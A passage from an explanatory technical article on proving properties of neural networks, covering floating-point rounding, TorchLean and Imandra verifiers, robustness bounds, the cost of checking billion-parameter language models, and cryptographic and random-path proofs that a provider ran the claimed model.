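so the outputs are 11/16 and 0. A Coq or Lean kernel can check this by definitional equality, as with 2 × 3 = 6.

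If we feed the outputs into the same layer again, we get 49/64 and 1/64, and a third pass gives 209/256 and 7/128. The largest denominator quadruples with each layer because every weight is a multiple of 1/4.

The weights of a trained network have more digits. A 32-bit float between 1/2 and 1 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, so with weights and inputs of this size, each layer adds 24 binary digits to the denominator. After 100 layers the denominator has over 2,400 digits. With very small weights, a layer can add as many as 149. Computing with numbers this long is slow but manageable, because their length grows only in proportion to the depth.

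Exact fractions do not work for a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models. Each attention layer multiplies computed numbers by each other, which roughly doubles their length in digits or more, so ten layers would make them about a thousand times longer. Attention layers also use the exponential function, and eˣ is irrational for every fraction x except 0, so the prover has to round these values or compute bounds on them.

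### Rounding and the order of addition

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100,000,000 the available numbers are 8 apart. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The first addition rounds back to 100,000,000, and the result is 0. If the neuron adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1. Over the real numbers the sum is always 1, so a correct theorem about the real-valued network can give the wrong output for the program people run.

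Graphics processors (GPUs) often split a long sum among many threads, and the order of addition may change from one run to the next, which can change the result. George and colleagues list other sources of disagreement. Compilers may rearrange sums or combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. Some systems replace very small numbers with zero. The IEEE 754 standard also leaves functions such as the exponential largely to software libraries, so two processors that follow it can still return different results. A theorem about a deployed network has to specify all of these details.

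These errors can matter for safety claims. George and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used numerical error to refute claims that networks were *robust*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change a network's answer.

### Software floats in Lean

A TorchLean user can interpret the same network definition over real numbers, intervals or floating-point numbers. For 32-bit floats, the framework includes `IEEE32Exec`, a definition in Lean's logic that specifies every bit of the result, including signed zeros and NaN. The kernel has checked a proof that each basic operation returns the exact real result, correctly rounded, as long as no overflow or NaN occurs. George and colleagues needed their own definition because the kernel could not then compute with Lean's built-in floats. Lean 4.33.0 later gave those floats a definition too.

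Floating-point arithmetic is slow when implemented in software. In one test, George and colleagues refined a neural controller with layers of width 100 by searching for inputs that violate a stability condition. This took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with `IEEE32Exec`, some 80,000 times as long. The comparison is not exact, because the Python search found nine violations among ten candidates and the Lean search found seven. Both searches ran as ordinary programs, so the kernel did not check the arithmetic.

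TorchLean can run networks on a GPU for speed, using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The Lean code then calls an external function, and only that function's name and type are available to the kernel. To apply a theorem about the Lean definition to the GPU's output, the user has to assume that the output agrees with the definition for the given hardware, libraries and order of addition. George and colleagues support some of these assumptions with tests. They also leave open whether an ordinary processor's floats match `IEEE32Exec`.

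A theorem can also cover a whole type of layer without running any network. TorchLean's documentation, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes a bound on the rounding error of a transformer block. The bound holds for any arithmetic that meets certain accuracy conditions, given bounds on the weights and on the exact intermediate results. The proof does not get longer for a larger model, but establishing these bounds for the trained weights again takes computation.

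### Bounds that cover every input in a region

A single run shows what a network does for one input, but a robustness proof has to cover infinitely many. In *interval bound propagation*, the program replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network.

Suppose the two outputs above are scores for two classes, and the network chooses the class with the higher score. Let x₁ range from 1/2 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1/2. The endpoints of these ranges show that h₁ lies between 3/8 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1/4. So h₁ is always at least 1/8 larger than h₂, and the network chooses the first class throughout the region.

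The true minimum difference is 3/8. As in the arctangent example, the interval method combines extremes that occur at different inputs. A sharper method, CROWN, bounds each neuron by a linear function of the inputs. Here z₂ lies between −3/4 and 1/4, and on that range

ReLU(z₂) ≤ z₂/4 + 3/16.

The two sides are equal at both ends of the range. Since h₁ = z₁ in this region, the difference h₁ − h₂ is at least

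z₁ − z₂/4 − 3/16 = (9x₁ − 3x₂ + 3)/16,

which is smallest when both inputs are 1/2, where it equals 3/8.

The Lean kernel has checked a theorem in TorchLean that interval propagation is sound for a fixed set of operations. The kernel did not run the programs that produced the reported robustness results. The only network among those results with a stated size classifies small images of digits. It has 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer, for a total of 650 parameters. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, a Lean program confirmed from precomputed bounds that changing each input by up to 0.02 would not change the answer. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

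A kernel could probably have handled this network. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,000 steps, so bounding the scores for all 360 images would take roughly half a billion steps, or about a minute at the invented rate used earlier of ten million steps a second.

George and colleagues also tried 30 robustness questions about MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a fully connected network needs at least 784 weights in its first layer.

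| Method | Run by | Proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Lean program | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean program | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjustable lower bounds | Lean program | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external program on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

α-CROWN proves more because it searches for better lower bounds. When z can be positive or negative, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. The external program can export its chosen values and bounds as a certificate. A Lean checker then recomputes each bound from the previous ones and rejects the certificate if they do not match. This saves the search, but the checker still has to pass bounds through the whole network. The 13 GPU results count as Lean results only after such a check.

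George and colleagues call the results of the Lean programs "Lean-verified", but these programs used Lean's built-in floats, which the kernel could not evaluate, so the results are verdicts and not theorems in the terms used earlier. Ordinary floats also round to the nearest number, which can push a computed lower bound above the true one. TorchLean has an interval arithmetic, based on `IEEE32Exec`, that rounds outward and is proved sound for individual operations. Its documentation states more precisely that a Lean proof requires both the checker's soundness theorem and "kernel-checked evidence of acceptance".

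### Checking Marabou's proofs in Imandra

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, check a verifier's certificates in the prover instead of running the network or the verifier there. The verifier, Marabou, searches for an input that violates a given property and can produce a certificate if none exists. They wrote the certificate checker in Imandra, an industrial programming language and theorem prover.

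For the layer above, a certificate that h₁ is always larger than h₂ can have a single split:

- If z₂ is negative, then h₂ = 0. Adding 3/4 times x₁ ≥ 1/2 and 1/2 times −x₂ ≥ −1/2 shows that z₁ ≥ 3/8, so h₁ is larger.
- Otherwise h₂ = z₂, and z₁ − z₂ = (3/4)x₂ + 3/4, which is at least 3/4.

The numbers 3/4 and 1/2 in the first case are Farkas multipliers, like those used in the linear programs for the Kepler conjecture. Each case contains only linear inequalities, so the checker only has to confirm that the multipliers work and that the cases cover every possibility. At worst, a certificate needs a separate case for every combination of active and inactive neurons, so each additional neuron doubles the number of cases.

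Imandra checked a proof that if the checker accepts a certificate, the system of equations and bounds has no solution. Desmartin and colleagues then tested the checker on two networks, using certificates smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per question:

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou, solving | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
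| Marabou's own C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The verified checker took almost five times as long as solving the problem, and about 8,000 and 900 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to exact arithmetic and to storing data in lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. They do not say whether Imandra compiled or interpreted the checker. A faster data structure might narrow the gap, as it did for the early verified SAT checkers.

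Some of the shortcuts that Marabou uses on larger networks also had to be turned off, because the soundness proof does not yet cover them. The reader has to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into equations. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding in the checker cannot cause a false answer. However, the theorem describes a network that computes with real numbers, not the rounded one that runs on a device.

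Sorted by the kind of checking, the largest networks with a stated size in these projects are small:

| Kind of checking | Network | What the prover checked | What ran as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software floats in TorchLean | controller, width 100 | rounding of each basic operation | the whole search |
| Robustness bounds in TorchLean | 650 parameters | soundness of interval propagation | the certificate checks |
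| Certificates in Imandra | 137 ReLU neurons | soundness of the checker | Marabou and the checker |

### Proving less, or computing less

Some useful theorems do not depend on the details of a network at all. George and colleagues cite a 2019 Coq development by Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart, known as MLCert, which proves *generalization bounds*. These limit a network's error rate on new data, given its error rate on a sample. Suppose a finished network misclassifies a share p of n randomly chosen test examples. By a standard inequality, its true error rate is, with 99% confidence, at most

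p + √(ln 100 / 2n).

For 10,000 examples, the second term is about 1.5 percentage points. A kernel needs to check the inequality only once, however large the network. But someone has to run the network on the test examples to find p, and if compiled code does this, the theorem has to take the count as an assumption. The bound also applies to random examples, so unlike a robustness proof, it does not rule out a rare input that an attacker could look for.

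*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead tries to shorten the computation by working out how the network reaches its answers. The test networks are one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The computation needed to try every input grows quickly, since four numbers with 64 possible values each give almost 17 million combinations. The more the researchers understood about a network, the less computation they needed to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. However, their explanations did not account for small errors in the weights, and a proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way. The paper identifies this as the main obstacle and suggests replacing the worst case with heuristic estimates of the typical case. Such estimates could cover larger networks, but they would no longer prove the bound.

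## What would it cost to check a proof about a network with billions of parameters?

The largest network that Desmartin and colleagues checked in Imandra had 137 ReLU neurons, while a language model can have billions of parameters. How far a proof can reach depends on what it claims:

- An *output claim* states that the network gave a particular output on a particular input.
- A *test-set claim* states how well the network does on a finite list of inputs.
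- A *region claim* states that the network behaves well on every input in some region.

### Running the network once

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token, plus operations for attention, whose number grows with the length of the text. For 7 billion parameters, 2N is 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

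An evaluator that performs a million operations a second would need 3.9 hours for one token, and one that performs a hundred million would need 140 seconds. These rates are illustrative but close to measured ones. In the earlier test with 2²⁷ recursive calls, Coq made about 0.9 million calls a second when evaluating step by step and 128 million in native code. Both estimates assume that a multiplication takes no longer than a function call, so they require a kernel with machine arithmetic. With binary numerals, each multiplication takes about 1,000 steps, and the slower evaluator would need 81 days for one token.

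The evaluator also has to hold the weights, which take up 56 GB at one 64-bit word each. Writing out every operation as a proof step would take far more space. At 100 bytes per step (an invented figure), each token would add 1.4 TB, and 1,600 tokens would take about as much space as the certificates for Schur number five.

Checking a text of 2,048 tokens would take 332 days at the slower rate and 3.3 days at the faster one. A test set of 10,000 such texts would take about 9,100 years at the slower rate and 91 years at the faster one. The texts are independent, so a thousand processors could finish the faster check in about a month. Those 91 processor-years are two and a half times what Heule needed to produce and check his Schur certificates. Checking a claim about a whole test set for a model of this size would therefore take a lot of computation, but it is conceivable as long as the reader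 trusts a compiler and machine arithmetic.

### Why region claims are harder

Nobody can run a network on every input in a region of real numbers, and running it on every possible text prompt is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² prompts of only five tokens. A proof therefore has to use bounds that cover many inputs at once.

Computing such bounds once by interval propagation takes only about twice as long as an ordinary run, or 280 seconds per token at the faster rate. But the bounds become looser with every layer. Suppose each layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b. Two layers then turn them into 2a and 2b. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the results lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4 because it ignores that a + b and a − b depend on the same two numbers. After 32 such layers, its range is 65,536 times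 as wide as the true range.

Linear bounds like those in CROWN avoid this loss, but they lose accuracy at each ReLU neuron whose input might be positive or negative. A verifier can recover the accuracy by splitting the proof into cases, as in Marabou's certificates, but fifty such neurons can lead to 2⁵⁰ cases, which would take ten billion years at 280 seconds each.

Verifiers usually need far fewer cases, because the bounds often settle a case before the verifier has fixed every neuron. However, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In that case, an evaluator that runs a hundred times faster can handle only six or seven more splits in the same time.

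### Checking matrix products with a random vector

For claims about outputs or test sets, most of the 2N operations are in matrix products. Freivalds' test can check a claimed product AB = C by multiplying both sides by a random vector.

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Let W be its weight matrix and X a matrix with one row of inputs for each of T tokens. Whoever ran the network supplies the claimed product Y = XW, and the checker compares Yr with X(Wr) for a random vector r. Computing the product directly takes T × 4,096² multiplications, while the test takes

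4,096² + 2 × T × 4,096.

For one token, the test takes slightly more work than computing the product, since computing Wr already uses every weight once. For 2,048 tokens, the test takes 34 million multiplications instead of 34 billion. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but the checker can wait for the complete text and test all the rows together.

A model with 7 billion parameters has as many weights as 417 of these matrices. Testing all of them for the 2,048-token text takes about 14 billion multiplications, as many as running the model on two tokens. At the faster rate, the check takes less than five minutes instead of 3.3 days. One trial is enough if the entries of r are drawn from a large range instead of just 0 and 1. With 2⁶⁰ possible values for each entry, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2⁶⁰.

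The checker still needs the claimed output of every matrix product, about 3.5 billion numbers for this text. It also has to verify the activation functions and attention by other means. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, attention requires over two billion exponentials for this text, because each head compares every token with the earlier ones.

The test also requires exact arithmetic. Rounding usually makes Yr and X(Wr) differ slightly even if the computation was done honestly, and a checker that accepts small differences could also accept small deliberate errors. The test therefore suits *quantized* models, which compute with integers of limited size.

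### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A company that sells access to a model may want to keep the weights secret, while its customers may want to know which model they are getting. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider convince a client that an output is correct without revealing the weights.

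*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents such a proof for language models. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider then proves that each answer came from the committed weights.

The matrix products rely on the *sumcheck protocol*, which lets a client check a long sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the provider claims that

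f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

adds up to 11 over the four points where x and y are 0 or 1. The check has three steps:

1. The provider adds up over y only and sends the result, 5x + 3. The client confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. The client then picks a random x, say 4, where the value is 23.
2. The provider sends f(4, y) = 8 + 7y. The client confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23, and picks a random y, say 5, where the value is 43.
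3. The client confirms that f(4, 5) = 43.

A provider who claimed a total of 12 would have to send something other than 5x + 3 in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly exposes the lie in a later step. zkLLM draws its random numbers from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. Each variable takes one round, so a sum of 16.8 million terms needs 24 rounds. The final value of f depends on the secret weights, so the provider sends that value along with a proof that it matches the commitment.

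Activation functions are not sums of products, so zkLLM uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs. To show that the values 2, 5 and 2 all appear in a table containing 2, 5 and 7, the provider states how often each entry occurs and proves that

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 2) = 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) + 0/(X + 7).

The client tests this equation at one random X.

Attention needs an extra step because it uses *softmax*, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight depends on the whole row, so a table would need an entry for every possible row. Instead, the provider subtracts a constant from every score in the row so that the exponentials of the shifted scores sum to 1. Each exponential is then a product of factors, one for each digit of the shifted score, and small tables can list these factors. The client checks the constant by confirming that each row of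 weights sums to 1 within a set tolerance, and does not check how the provider found it.

Sun and colleagues measured the cost for texts of 2,048 tokens on one Nvidia A100 GPU:

| Model | Commitment, once per model | Proving | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
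| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |

The largest OPT model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, but its proofs take less than ten times as long to generate. For the test set of 10,000 texts, generating proofs about Llama-2-7B would take 72 days on one such GPU, and a client could verify them all in under seven hours.

Results for other systems are hard to compare. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested a system called DeepProve on 32 processor threads. Proofs for 16 tokens averaged 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8, so here too, processing many tokens together takes less time per token. Polyhedra advertises that its *zkPyTorch* takes about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on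 a single processor core, but this is the vendor's own figure.

### What a cryptographic proof asks the client to assume

A 183 kB proof is much smaller than any certificate that records the computation, and verifying it takes seconds, but the client has to accept several assumptions that checking with a kernel does not require.

The commitment in zkLLM is secure only if nobody can solve the *discrete logarithm problem*, which is to find how many times a known operation was repeated to reach a given result. A large quantum computer could solve it. *NanoZK* (2026), a system that proves a model's computation layer by layer, relies on the same assumption. The client must also know that the commitment belongs to the right model and choose random numbers that the provider cannot predict. In non-interactive systems, a hash function usually supplies these numbers.

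The claim also changes slightly, because the proof covers a quantized version of the network. In zkLLM, quantization causes a total error of about 0.01 in attention, which Sun and colleagues consider comparable to ordinary half-precision rounding. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 7.036 to 7.049 for Llama-2-7B. But a provider who runs the floating-point version for customers and the integer version for proofs may sometimes get two different answers.

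A proof assistant could run the client's program, but this would not produce a theorem about the network, because no theorem guarantees that every claim the program accepts is true. A provider who knew the random numbers in advance could get the program to accept a proof of a false claim. One could prove in a proof assistant that cheating rarely succeeds, given the cryptographic assumption, but the program's acceptance of a claim about the network's output would still not make that claim a theorem.

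### Checking one random path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues consider these proofs too slow for everyday use. They put the usual overhead of proving a computation at a factor of a thousand or more. Their method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the network.

The provider runs the model and commits to every neuron's output with a tree of hashes, which fixes all the values at once. The client then picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider reveals that neuron's output, weights and inputs, and the client recomputes the output. The client picks one of those inputs at random, checks the neuron that produced it in the same way, and repeats this until the path reaches the network's input. Checking isolated neurons worked less well, because the differences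 between two models tended to appear only in the later layers.

To test whether a path can expose a substituted model, Anchuri and colleagues trained two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 images of dogs, the two models' internal values differed measurably along all the paths they tested. They found similar differences between versions of Llama-2-7B. None of their attempts to forge internal values that would pass the check, for example by gradient descent, succeeded over millions of paths.

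These experiments suggest only that a provider who runs a very different model is likely to get caught. More careful tampering is harder to catch. Anchuri and colleagues note that a provider could change a single neuron in a layer of N and compute everything after it correctly. A random path finds that neuron with probability 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need about 18,900 paths for a 99% chance of finding it. Each path examines one neuron per layer, so checking all 4,096 would take less work and be certain to find the change.

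Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect language models against such attacks. They argue that weak checks can still deter cheating if a provider answers many queries and faces a heavy penalty when caught. That seems reasonable for a provider tempted to cheat to save money, but not for one with a reason to falsify a single important answer.

They also describe a protocol that uses two providers and assumes at least one is honest. If the providers disagree about an output, they compare their computations at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they first diverge, and so on. For 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 34 comparisons isolate a single disputed operation. Even a minimal kernel could check that operation, provided both providers had agreed on the order of operations and the rounding. But if both providers are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, the protocol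 won't detect the error.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

None of these methods reduces the number of inputs that a proof has to consider. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to reduce it for the small transformers described earlier, which pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers, which have 8,320 parameters each and an average accuracy of 99.92%.

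Each proof has the same two parts as computational reflection. A general theorem states that, for any model with this architecture, a certain program returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The researchers then run the program on a particular model's weights. They compared 102 such programs, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy bound | Time at a million operations a second |
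|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 4.5 years |
| Consider at most three distinct numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 34 s |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2 s |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2 s |

The 34-second strategy relies on the model's structure. The model is right on an input if it is right on every sequence made only from the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from the input.

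The two-second strategies use an explanation of what the model learned. Its attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can therefore group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for them.

A simple change to the cruder bound doubled the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but there is only enough compute to vary two variables at a time. Minimizing f and g separately gives a valid lower bound, but it may be too low because f and g can reach their minima at different values of y. The better bound first moves the average of g over z, which depends only on y, into the first term. The rest of g varies little, so minimizing it separately loses less accuracy.

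The savings grow with the length of the input. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The strategy with at most three distinct numbers guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

But the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a one-layer model with 32,000 tokens and inputs of length 2,048, that is around 10²⁰ operations, ignoring constant factors, which would take over 40,000 years at the faster rate. For the strategies based on the explanation, the number grows with the square of the vocabulary size, which reduces the estimate to between one and two years. At this scale, understanding the model saves far more time than a faster evaluator could.

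Each additional layer would also add to the worst-case errors. Even in the one-layer models, replacing several matrices with simple approximations gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. They regard scaling to large models as an open question that depends on whether anyone can explain those models accurately enough.

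*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and describes the method as useful mainly for judging explanations. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Judging explanations may be the method's most practical use for now, since even a loose bound shows researchers where their understanding is incomplete.

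### Trusted code and the claims still out of reach

| Method | Claim about a model with billions of parameters | Outcome | What the reader has to trust besides a small kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native evaluation | output or test set | theorem, in Lean with added axioms | compiler, runtime, machine arithmetic |
| Freivalds' test | matrix products in a quantized model | verdict with a tiny chance of error | checking program, source of random numbers |
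| zkLLM | output or test set, for a quantized model | verdict | verification program, random numbers, discrete logarithm assumption, commitment to the right weights |
| Random paths | no very different model produced the output | statistical evidence | checking program, hash function, experiments on a few models |
| Compact proofs | none so far | written theorem and a program's output | bounding program, floating-point arithmetic |

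In principle, a small kernel could produce a theorem for the last row, because it could run a program of 2²⁵ operations itself. The published proofs do not include such a theorem. The researchers computed their bounds in floating-point arithmetic and left the difference from real numbers to future work.

None of these methods has established a region claim about a model with billions of parameters. The compact proofs come closest to that kind of claim, since they cover every possible input of a small model. But they bound only average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95% still allows almost 840,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

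Many properties people want from a language model also have no formal statement to prove. People can define "returns the largest number" in a proof assistant, but not yet "never gives dangerous advice". Proofs about training do not provide that definition either. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that a provider trained a language model as claimed, though Sun and colleagues had feared such proofs might be impractical. Such a proof concerns where the weights came from. If the trained model gives dangerous advice, a proof of inference can confirm only that the advice came from that model.
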